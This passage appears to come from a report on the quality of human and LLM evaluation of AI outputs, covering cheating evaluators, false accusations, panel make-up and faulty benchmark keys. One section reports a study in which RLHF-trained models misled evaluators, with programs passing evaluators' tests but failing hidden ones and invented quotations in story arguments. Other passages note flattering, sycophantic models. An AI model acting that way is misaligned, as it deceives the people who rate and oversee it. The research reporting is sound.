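4. Average the results, giving larger groups more weight.

Suppose the LLM chose A for every comparison in a group, and people chose A for 60 percent of them. An evaluator who copies the LLM always picks A, so they match a colleague 60 percent of the time whether or not the two are looking at the same comparison, and they score zero. Someone who guesses also scores about zero. Two evaluators who read the answers might match 75 percent of the time on the same comparison. On different comparisons they would match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time, so each scores 0.75 − 0.52 = 0.23.

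Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 real comparisons of chatbot answers, each rated by four people. They replaced some of the evaluators with simulated cheats who copied GPT-4, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common rating. Given one real evaluator and one cheat, the method scored the real one higher about 85 percent of the time on average. Dawid and Skene's method did so 68 percent of the time on average, but 41 percent or less in the worst tenth of trials, where it usually scored the cheat higher. Older methods often did better when none of the cheats used AI.

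A method that is right 85 percent of the time isn't accurate enough to justify dismissing anyone. It also works best if the client uses the same model as the cheats. The researchers had to assume that everyone in the original data was honest. A low score can't distinguish someone who copied the LLM from someone who has the same taste.

### Requests, blocked pasting and monitoring

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* also tested ways to discourage AI use among 720 Prolific workers. With no measures in place, an estimated 28 percent or so used AI. The estimate fell to 16 percent when the researchers directly asked workers not to use it and showed the text as an image to prevent copying. A vaguer request to use "your own words" made almost no difference.

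The direct request also reduced the share of keywords that workers kept by 5.8 percent. The researchers suspect that people became nervous about reusing phrases from the original, even when they wrote the summary themselves.

Blocking pasting had worse side effects when Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk. Suspected AI use fell, but 29 percent of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. In addition, 14 percent of responses had no record of typing, perhaps because those participants had disabled the survey's script and could paste anyway. A vendor that blocks pasting also loses its best evidence against anyone who still uses AI. Xu and Malkin recommend that researchers allow pasting and record it.

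Recording everything on a worker's screen goes much further. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Mercor's data breach allegedly exposed screenshots of workers' computers, recorded interviews and facial biometric data, and that at least seven class actions followed within weeks. On a project like Lily, a screenshot could also contain a user's private conversation. Even with screen recording, an evaluator can photograph the screen and ask a chatbot on their phone.

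Vendors could also allow some uses of AI. When Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, about half of those who answered a question about this would accept AI use in some circumstances, most often for polishing grammar. An evaluator with good judgment but poor English could then write a clear critique. The vendor would have to trust them not to ask the chatbot which answer was better, and this limit is much harder to enforce than a complete ban. Respondents also suggested fair pay and shorter, more interesting tasks. These changes might have helped the contractor who wanted "a little boost" more than another warning.

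### False accusations

Even a fairly accurate check will accuse many innocent people if most workers follow the rules. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of a vendor's 10,000 workers use AI. A check that catches 90 percent of the AI users and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else would flag 900 AI users and 450 innocent workers.

- Of the 1,000 people who use AI, it flags 900.
- Of the 9,000 who don't, it flags 450.

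The vendor accuses 1,350 people, and a third of them (450) are innocent. That share depends heavily on how common AI use is.

| Workers who use AI | People accused | Innocent people accused | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 670 | 490 | 73% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 450 | 33% |
| 30% | 3,050 | 350 | 11% |

A flag that an evaluator used AI is weak evidence if AI use is as rare in the vendor's workforce as it was among Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants. The same flag would nearly always be right on Mechanical Turk, where AI use is much more common.

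Checking every task makes honest workers more likely to be falsely flagged at some point. If each honest task has an independent 5 percent chance of a false flag, someone who submits 50 tasks has a 92 percent chance of at least one. Even at 1 percent per task, the chance is 39 percent. A vendor that dismissed people after a single flag would eventually lose most of its honest workers.

A second check helps a great deal if it relies on different evidence. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it would still flag 810 of the 900 AI users, but only about 23 of the 450 innocent people. Two reviewers who both distrust em dashes don't make independent mistakes, because someone who has always used many em dashes may fail both checks.

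Researchers often act on weaker evidence than this. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 39 percent of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use rejected submissions, and the same share blocked workers, even though the most common clues were style and speed. Because OpenAI's reviewers keep their reasons secret, an innocent evaluator can't defend themselves with an earlier writing sample or a record of their typing. Before dismissing anyone, a vendor could ask them to explain some recent ratings on a call, which would be hard for someone who had never read the answers.

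### Guessing and sabotage

Some evaluators give bad ratings without using AI. A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they sometimes "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly" and sometimes pick the worst answer to sabotage the training. They said "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse," though they doubted that their ratings mattered much when hundreds of other people were rating too.

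This is one anonymous person, so it tells us little about how common sabotage is. There is better evidence of careless work, such as the spammers in the two datasets that Fleisig and colleagues studied.

How bad ratings affect a release decision depends on their type. In the invented release test described earlier, evaluators preferred the new model on 56 percent of prompts, and the developer needed 55 percent to release it. The table shows the expected result if one rating in ten is bad.

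| What happens to one rating in ten | Expected preference for the new model |
|---|---|
| Nothing, all ratings are honest | 56.0% |
| The evaluator guesses | 55.4% |
| The evaluator picks the answer they like less | 54.8% |
| A chatbot chooses, and prefers the new model 80% of the time | 58.4% |
| A chatbot chooses, and prefers the old model 80% of the time | 52.4% |

Evaluators who guess move the result towards 50 percent. Saboteurs move it twice as far, which in this case is enough to stop the release. Evaluators who copy their ratings from a chatbot with a strong preference distort the result more than either group, because most of their ratings favour the same model. Saboteurs could distort it as much only if they agreed on which model to vote for, and Cox found no sign that they did.

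A consistent saboteur is fairly easy to catch because they get far more gold items wrong than someone who guesses. Dawid and Skene's method can even use their ratings, since an evaluator who always picks the worse answer reveals which one is better. Mixing sabotage with random choices, as Cox's contractor did, makes the pattern less clear. A more careful saboteur could answer the obvious questions correctly and pick the worse answer only when the two were close. They would pass most gold items and, on the close comparisons, look much like an honest evaluator with unusual taste.

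## Whether ratings that agree are also correct

Evaluators who work honestly and without a chatbot can still all be wrong. Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit. Answer A is well written and gives 30 days. Answer B is clumsy but gives 21 days, which is the legal limit where the tenant lives. Five evaluators who don't know the law compare the answers, and all pick A. Their ratings are reliable, but they are a valid measure of which answer reads better, not of which one will help the tenant.

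Buying more ratings doesn't solve this problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for what the client sees when evaluators make mistakes:

share accepted = s × θ + α × (1 − θ)

If 70 percent of a model's answers are correct, and evaluators accept 95 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, they accept 78.5 percent of all answers. Ten times as many ratings would make that figure more precise, but it would still overstate the share of correct answers by 8.5 points. A client who knows both acceptance rates, perhaps because specialists have checked a sample, can calculate the correct share: (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.70.

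A client who only wants to know which of two models is better may not need the correction if evaluators make the same mistakes about both. But suppose the new model is correct only 65 percent of the time and writes its wrong answers so well that evaluators accept 60 percent of them. They would accept about 83 percent of its answers overall, and the worse model would score higher than the better one.

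### Two panels and the same summaries

SummEval is a public collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. Sixteen systems each summarised the same 100 news articles, and three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, had a language model score the same 1,600 summaries and compared its scores with each group's ratings. The model's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd workers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

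The crowd workers weren't clicking at random, since one worker's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four. From the smallest judge model Narayanan tried to the largest, which was 64 times its size, the correlation with the experts' ratings rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with the crowd's stayed close to zero. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did.

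Narayanan measured how much of the variation in each panel's scores depended on which system wrote the summary. It was 18 to 34 percent for the experts, depending on the criterion, and about 1 percent for the crowd, which is what chance would produce. The article being summarized explained 11 to 16 percent of the variation in the crowd's scores, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. Perhaps people gave higher marks to summaries of stories they found interesting or easy to follow. A client choosing between the 16 systems would have learned almost nothing from the crowd's scores.

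Checking agreement wouldn't have warned the client. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowd and 0.41 for the experts in their first round, when they rated independently, so a client who picked a panel by its agreement would have chosen the crowd. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores.

Narayanan warns against concluding that crowd workers are less skilled or do poor work. SummEval's organisers had screened these workers, accepted only native English speakers and paid them $12 an hour on average. Only the experts had a second round, so the study can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of who did the rating. It also doesn't show that the experts were right.

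### Hotel descriptions and translations

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) did find poor work. The researchers paid 124 people on Prolific to check short AI-written hotel highlights against the hotels' descriptions and mark any errors. Only 24 percent passed the attention checks, which the researchers had designed to be easy. In one, a highlight for a hotel in Dubai promised views across the Hudson River. The workers were native English speakers with approval scores above 90 percent, and they earned a bonus if they passed.

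Specialists at the hotel search company trivago then looked at 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 weren't errors. The problem was worse with long descriptions. The researchers suspect that people who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as wrong, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. Workers who share this habit will agree on many errors that don't exist.

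The format of the task may have made things worse. For an earlier set of highlights, evaluators only had to say what kind of error each one contained, if any. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed the one attention check, about two thirds of the original 30 ratings for each highlight remained (19 to 22). The later workers faced two checks, but if a third of them had failed each check independently, 44 percent would have passed both. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks with long texts and potentially subjective judgments, but they base this broad conclusion on one task that cost less than £800.

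Translation allows a fairer comparison of crowds and experts. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate ten English translations of Chinese news articles, two by people and eight by machines, on the same scale from 0 to 6. The professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd ranked them second and seventh. The crowd's average scores for all ten fell between 4.83 and 5.11, so it hardly distinguished the best translation from the worst. Noise may explain part of the crowd's result, because each passage had three ratings from professionals and only one from the crowd.

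The official ratings from a 2020 translation competition were less accurate. Crowd workers rated nine translations and ranked the only human one last. They compared each version with another human translation instead of the Chinese original, which probably explains some of the error. Some automatic metrics matched the professionals' rankings better than these crowd ratings did.

Machine translation has improved since then, and professionals now have trouble judging it too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, compared human annotators with four language models on marking translation errors. It scored the overlap between annotators' marks from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared). On a public set of English–German and Chinese–English translations, the overlap was 0.51 between two people and 0.39 to 0.44 between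 models and people. Two people scored just 0.10 on which passages had no errors. Agreement on overall quality was well below Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.67 for both people and models.

Raters disagreed most about minor errors. These errors matter more as translation systems improve, because good systems make too few major errors to distinguish one system from another. A client who pays professionals to compare two excellent systems may therefore still not get a reliable ranking, although professionals would have been well worth the money in 2020.

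### Training a model to persuade evaluators

RLHF can pass evaluators' habits on to a model, including a preference for answers that sound confident. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF could make a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. The researchers collected outputs from before and after RLHF and asked people to judge whether each was correct, without saying which version of the model had produced it. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes for each question about a story. Ten students with programming experience had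 ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

The researchers trained the story model in two ways, each using a different reward model. One had learned from judgments of similar arguments about stories, and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers.

| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
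|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong on 58.5 percent of two-option questions, which is worse than chance.

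The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become lazier. One of the trained model's programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the full set, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of that set. On the stories, the trained model invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing.

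#### A flaw in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training unrealistic and much more likely to reward persuasion. The code cut the stories so short that, in about 87 percent of cases, the model didn't get enough text to determine the right answer. The reward model didn't receive the stories at all, so it could only score arguments on how plausible they sounded.

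Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but they showed both models the full story, used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings, though they found that the programming code also cut off about a third of the problems. Wen told them that cutting the stories was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either.

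The critique does not undermine the human results. People did approve more wrong answers from the trained models, and they worked under time limits like those Google's raters face. But the experiment is weak evidence of how often normal training produces such a model, and its error rates can't be used as estimates for the chatbots of 2026. In the corrected version, the model used the story to find the right answer because doing so could earn it more reward.

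The bug does resemble a real problem on rating projects. A reward model without access to the story is much like an evaluator with no time to check a source, or a GlobalLogic rater who must score the parts of a cardiology answer that they understand. If most ratings come from people in that position, the reward model has little data for learning to tell a correct answer from a plausible one.

Sycophancy is a milder version of the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on those preferences sometimes made the model less truthful. It also mentions the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but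 attribute this to training on user feedback. Users and paid evaluators may reward different things, so those failures don't show how much of the problem comes from vendors' ratings.

### Wrong answers in an exam written by experts

A developer could avoid some of these problems by asking specialists to write questions with definite answers. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. They awarded prizes from a $500,000 pool to only the best 550 questions and offered contributors co-authorship of the paper. The exam became one of the best-known tests of AI models, but many of its answers were wrong.

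The way the organisers selected questions probably raised the share with wrong answer keys. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Humanity's Last Exam* that human reviewers considered a question only after leading AI models had failed it. This removes easy questions but keeps nearly all of those with a wrong key, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80 percent of the sound ones. That leaves 190 sound questions and about 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5 to about 21 percent.

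The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools. FutureHouse found that about 29 percent of the exam's text-only biology and chemistry questions had answers that conflicted with published research, and it released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Human reviewers could have caught the faulty questions, according to the article, but they spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answer fully.

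Phan and colleagues later added their own checks to a revised version of their paper. They estimated expert disagreement at 15.4 percent for the exam and about 18 percent for a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25 percent when they counted disagreement in a way closer to FutureHouse's. An expert who disagrees with an answer key may be mistaken, so none of these figures is an exact error rate. The organisers have started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep correcting.

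The largest correction so far comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists review every question and several AI models attempt it, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation that came with the answer, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

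One faulty question concerned a technique for speeding up language models, in which a small model suggests words and a large one accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the large model would accept a suggestion if both were the same model. The contributor answered "slightly less than always", because chips can produce tiny differences in calculation. In theory the answer is "always", and the answer key now uses that. The contributor clearly knew the subject but mistook a hardware quirk for a property of the method.

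Correcting the exam raised models' scores by about 8 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5.2 went from 33 to 43 percent overall, and from 14 to 52 percent on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The order of the seven models with published before-and-after scores stayed the same, apart from a tie that the corrections broke. The wrong answer keys had lowered every model's score by a similar amount, so they matter much more to a developer measuring what a model can do than to one deciding which model is better.

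The corrected scores also call for some caution. Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so they may have been more likely to catch errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them. Alibaba also makes Qwen, one of the models tested, but Qwen gained 8.2 points, less than most of the others, so the corrections don't seem to have favoured it.

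### When an LLM judge can replace a panel

Vendors usually justify an LLM judge by showing that its scores match human ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that this works only if the human ratings are themselves valid. A judge that matched the five evaluators in the deposit example would always rate the answer with the wrong deadline higher.

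The panel can also lead a vendor to reject a good LLM judge. If SummEval had published only its crowd ratings, Narayanan's judge would have looked useless, even though it followed the experts' ratings fairly well. A vendor that adjusts a judge's prompt until the scores match a panel's builds that panel's preferences into the judge. Applause accepts a score when two LLM judges agree, but if the vendor tuned both to the same panel, they may well share its mistakes.

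Researchers often ask the judge and the panel different questions. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that used SummEval to validate judges on fluency. One didn't define fluency, another used its own definition, and the third used SummEval's but also asked about "disfluency", which is a speech disorder. The scales differed too. One ran from 1 to 3 and another from 1 to 100, while SummEval's evaluators had used 1 to 5.

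Comparing the judge with one member of the panel is more informative. On relevance, Narayanan's judge had a correlation of 0.59 with the expert panel, the same as one expert had with the other two. On fluency, the judge's correlation was only 0.43, compared with 0.79 for an expert. A client could reasonably have let this judge replace one of the experts on relevance, but not on fluency. The experts had seen one another's scores, which made their agreement harder to match, and the judge was a fairly small model by current standards.

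When panel members disagree with each other, a model can match them without being reliable. In Almaghout and colleagues' study, Qwen agreed with people about which translations had no errors slightly more than people agreed with each other, but its agreement score was only 0.15. Replacing a person with Qwen for that task would save money but would not make the result more dependable.

The judge also has to be good at the whole task, not just the obvious cases. In Schmidtová and colleagues' hotel study, Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed the attention check that most crowd workers failed. Yet o3-mini missed most of the subtler errors, while GPT-4o, another judge, marked far too many errors. A count of how many of a highlight's words also appeared in the hotel's description correlated 0.63 with the share of people who saw an error in the highlight, although this method can't distinguish "pool" from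 "no pool".

An imperfect LLM judge can still be useful. If specialists with enough time check a few hundred of its verdicts, the client can estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then correct the overall score it gives with the formula for human evaluators. These estimates hold only for outputs like those the specialists checked. A new model may make different mistakes or ones that are harder to spot, especially if the developer trained it on the same judge's scores, so the specialists would have to check a new sample.

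## How the choice of evaluators changes the result

Suppose a developer wants to know which of two answers, X or Y, its users would prefer. People in group A prefer X 70 percent of the time, and people in group B prefer it 40 percent of the time. If 80 percent of the panel belongs to group A, X wins easily:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

But if only 30 percent of the product's users belong to group A, Y wins by a little:

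0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40% = 49%

The raters made no mistakes and could all have passed every quality check. More ratings from the same mix of people wouldn't help. In this example, X is the right choice when group A makes up more than a third of the population, so the developer needs to know who its users are as well as who rated the answers.

### Who rated InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives a few details about the people who rated InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI found them through Upwork and Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey.

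| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 35 | 74% |
| 65 or older | 0% |
| Filipino | 22% |
| Bangladeshi | 22% |
| American | 17% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 89% |

Each respondent accounts for about five percentage points in this survey, so probably three of them were American. In a similar OpenAI survey two years earlier, 45 percent of the 21 raters who responded were American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

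These raters may have had more similar tastes than their nationalities suggest, because OpenAI chose people who agreed with its own researchers about which answers were better and which text was sensitive. The soft cut-off was 75 percent agreement. OpenAI said it couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria "for legal reasons". Instead, it asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

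Developers have not become much more open since. *Decoding Alignment* examined the public documentation for six families of models from five companies, up to GPT-5. Most developers described the rating task but said little about how they chose and trained evaluators or how the evaluators' backgrounds might have affected the data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still lists how a lack of diversity among evaluators affects the finished model as an open question.

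How much a panel's make-up matters depends on what the developer wants from it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for evaluators: extension, evidence and authority. OpenAI's raters extended the researchers' judgment to more answers than the researchers could read, which anyone who applies the rules well can do. In its 2022 research, Anthropic treated ratings more like evidence. It let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", didn't filter them by agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. If evaluators have authority to decide on behalf of the public, the choice of panel can decide the result, as it did with X and Y.

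### Safety ratings

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports safety ratings of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Instead of the usual three to five raters, 123 people in the United States judged every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers removed 19 people for careless work. The other 104 rated conversations "safe" about 60 percent of the time, "unsafe" 33 percent and "unsure" 6 percent.

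Aroyo and colleagues concluded that some demographic characteristics influence safety ratings more than others. Which group agreed most among itself depended on the measure. It was Latine raters by a chance-corrected measure and White raters by the share of people choosing the most popular answer.

The difference between the public and specialists was clearer. Google's trust and safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34 percent of the 350 conversations. In 30 percent, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4 percent it was the reverse. The experts write the guidelines, but they aren't necessarily right. Still, a client who hired them instead of the crowd would have seen about 105 conversations change from safe to unsafe, however carefully the crowd had been balanced by age and ethnicity.

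*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports larger differences between groups. In total, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany gave 27,375 ratings of chatbot responses. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives rated them 27.9 percent higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher than White participants did. These differences are relative, so they don't show how many points on the scale separated the groups. The researchers also trained models on different groups' ratings, and the models behaved differently, so a panel's make-up can affect the product as well as the score.

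### Preferences between models

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models in late 2023 and rate the replies. The models' ranking changed with the participants' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa.

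Regional taste may not explain all of this. Random samples of 100 participants produced noisy rankings, and some regional groups were small. People also chose their own topics, and some models did much better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones. But when people from different backgrounds asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, they still preferred different replies.

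The researchers then tested the effect of letting a panel choose one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups from the US participants, found the model each group rated highest, and checked how well that model suited other people.

- Panels of 10 or 20 people were more likely than panels of 100 to choose a model that suited the population badly.
- Panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population than representative panels of 100.
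- Panels of 100 White people chose slightly better models for the population on average than representative panels did, but worse ones for people who weren't White.

A client who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White panel. Even the most popular model, when it appeared beside three others, was a participant's first choice only 45 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance.

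*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports the largest comparison by demographic group. In the project, called HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models in pairs. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and picked the better one or declared a tie. The three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to panels filtered by demographics and so benefits if clients think demographics matter, but they have released their data.

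Age made the most difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In Britain it came second with the younger group and tenth with the older one.

A difference of 2.8 places out of 28 may be less than it seems, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable and a tiny change in score could move one of them several places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among older people in both countries. A developer building a general assistant could reasonably have ignored age and chosen Gemini, but one building an app for American students might have chosen Magistral. These models are now out of date, so the pattern by age is more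 useful than the ranking.

The panel's diversity helped little in comparing the models on safety. Participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65 percent of the time, but only 10 percent of the time when choosing an overall winner. More than 70 percent of the conversations were requests for information, and the answers to a recipe request rarely show which of two models is safer. A client who wants to know whether groups differ on safety has to give them conversations where safety is at issue, as Aroyo and colleagues did.

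### Why demographics predict individual ratings poorly

Other research suggests that demographics matter much less. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used 5,002 people's ratings of whether online comments were toxic. The researchers trained a model to predict each person's ratings, then added information about gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This did not significantly improve the predictions. For women, the prediction score was 62.2 out of 100 without group information, 62.3 with it, and 62.4 when the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

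That model had already learned from each person's own ratings, so there may have been little left for the groups to explain. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test by predicting the ratings of people the model had never seen. They combined data on five tasks, including politeness, offensiveness and the safety ratings from DICES. Knowing someone's age, gender, race and education barely improved the predictions.

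Both findings can be true because a group's average is a poor guide to any one member. Assuming otherwise is called the ecological fallacy. The table compares the groups from the start of this section with two groups whose preferences are more alike. The last two rows show how often someone could correctly guess one person's preference if the two groups were the same size.

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
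|---|---|---|
| Group A prefers X | 70% | 60% |
| Group B prefers X | 40% | 52% |
| Panel that is 80% group A | 64% | 58.4% |
| Users who are 30% group A | 49% | 54.4% |
| Correct guesses without knowing the group | 55% | 56% |
| Correct guesses knowing the group | 65% | 56% |

With the narrow gap, X is the best guess for everyone, so knowing a person's group never changes the guess. But the panel's result is still four points higher than the users' would be. If the developer releases a model once it reaches 55 percent, as in the earlier example, the panel would approve a model that the users wouldn't.

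The make-up of a panel therefore matters to a client even though demographics predict individuals poorly, but one older evaluator can't represent the views of older people in general. Even with the wide gap, where most of group B prefers Y, there is about a 32 percent chance that most of a panel's five evaluators from group B will prefer X.

#### What individual tailoring adds

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in the first PRISM study two years earlier. Each person talked to four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. One was the ordinary model. Another had instructions that included either the person's demographics or a profile that also drew on their earlier ratings. The researchers had trained a third version on everyone's ratings together, and a fourth that also adapted to each person's ratings.

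People preferred the two trained models to the others, but adapting to the individual added only a little. Ratings pooled from a varied group seem to capture much of what people like in a chatbot. The experiment had no model trained on a narrow group, though, so it can't show how much the variety contributed.

Both trained models also became wordier, more flattering and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. People from many countries had rewarded these habits. A diverse panel can correct for tastes that differ between groups, but not for a liking for flattery that most people share.

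#### Answers without opinions

Some differences between evaluators may not reflect differences of opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer questions they have no settled view on, or understand the same question differently. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

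The inconsistent answers were skewed in one direction, so they didn't cancel out. If one group has more people who answer without a firm view, perhaps because the question makes less sense to them, a client could mistake the result for a difference in values. Asking the same people again would help distinguish a lack of firm views from a real difference in values.

### Matching evaluators to the subject

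A vendor can recruit people who have something in common with the system's intended users, rather than a cross-section of the public. Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, tested this with 1,198 posts from six Reddit forums, including ones for fathers, mothers, veterans and non-binary people. The 321 raters, some of whom shared the identity of the forum's community, judged how much distress each post expressed and whether its author was seeking support.

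Matching made little difference on average. Matched raters saw distress in 77.2 percent of cases and unmatched raters in 77.1 percent. The researchers also estimated each community's consensus from its matched raters, excluding the rater being checked. Matched raters agreed with this consensus on distress 82.3 percent of the time and unmatched raters 80.5 percent. Matching brought no clear benefit on whether the author wanted support.

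The study may have understated the effect, because the researchers mostly selected posts with obvious signs of distress, which anybody can recognise. Among 240 posts chosen without that filter, the communities differed more. On the fathers' forum, the odds that a father saw distress were about seven times those for an outsider, although the true figure could be anywhere from two to 22. Outsiders thought veterans were seeking support in 86 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for veterans themselves. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing several communities. A vendor that tests matching on its clearest examples may wrongly conclude that it isn't worth paying for.

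However, the difference may come from context rather than identity. Matched raters knew which forum a post came from, and those who didn't already use the forum spent five to ten minutes browsing it. The other raters saw only the text. Matched raters who were new to a forum agreed with its consensus 82.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent for existing users. Outsiders might have done as well with the same introduction, which would be much cheaper than recruiting existing users, but Aquilina and colleagues didn't test this.

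Matching also requires the vendor to know sensitive information about evaluators before they start work. A data breach like Mercor's would harm evaluators if it exposed which of them are veterans or non-binary. In DICES, by contrast, raters described themselves after finishing the task and could decline to answer any question.

### Quotas, weighting and separate results

#### Quotas

A vendor can set quotas so that the panel has the same mix of groups as the client's users. A panel might need 300 people from group A and 700 from group B, when only a fifth of the vendor's applicants are in group B. The vendor would then have to screen about 3,500 people and turn away most of group A.

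The number of quotas grows quickly when characteristics are combined. Aroyo and colleagues planned to recruit about ten people for each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Adding two genders and three levels of education would make 72 combinations and require about 720 people. Even with 12 combinations, they missed their targets, and their final panel had 49 people from Generation Z and 27 from Generation X or older.

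Removing raters who fail quality checks can unbalance the demographic mix again. Aroyo and colleagues removed six of 29 Black raters and none of 22 Latine raters. The difference could be chance with numbers this small, but a vendor should check its quotas after removing people as well as before.

Even a balanced group of evaluators can produce unbalanced ratings if some people complete far more tasks than others. In the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the typical annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. If every conversation counts equally, the busiest annotator has nearly ten times the influence of a typical one. The vendor can cap the number of tasks per person or give each person the same total weight.

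#### Weighting

Weighting corrects the panel's mix of groups after the ratings are collected. In the example with the wide gap, group A is 80 percent of the panel but 30 percent of the users, so each of its ratings counts as 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Each rating from group B counts as 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The weighted result is 49 percent, the same as users would have given.

The cost is precision, because most of the answer now depends on a fifth of the panel. Survey researchers estimate the number of equally weighted ratings that would be just as precise:

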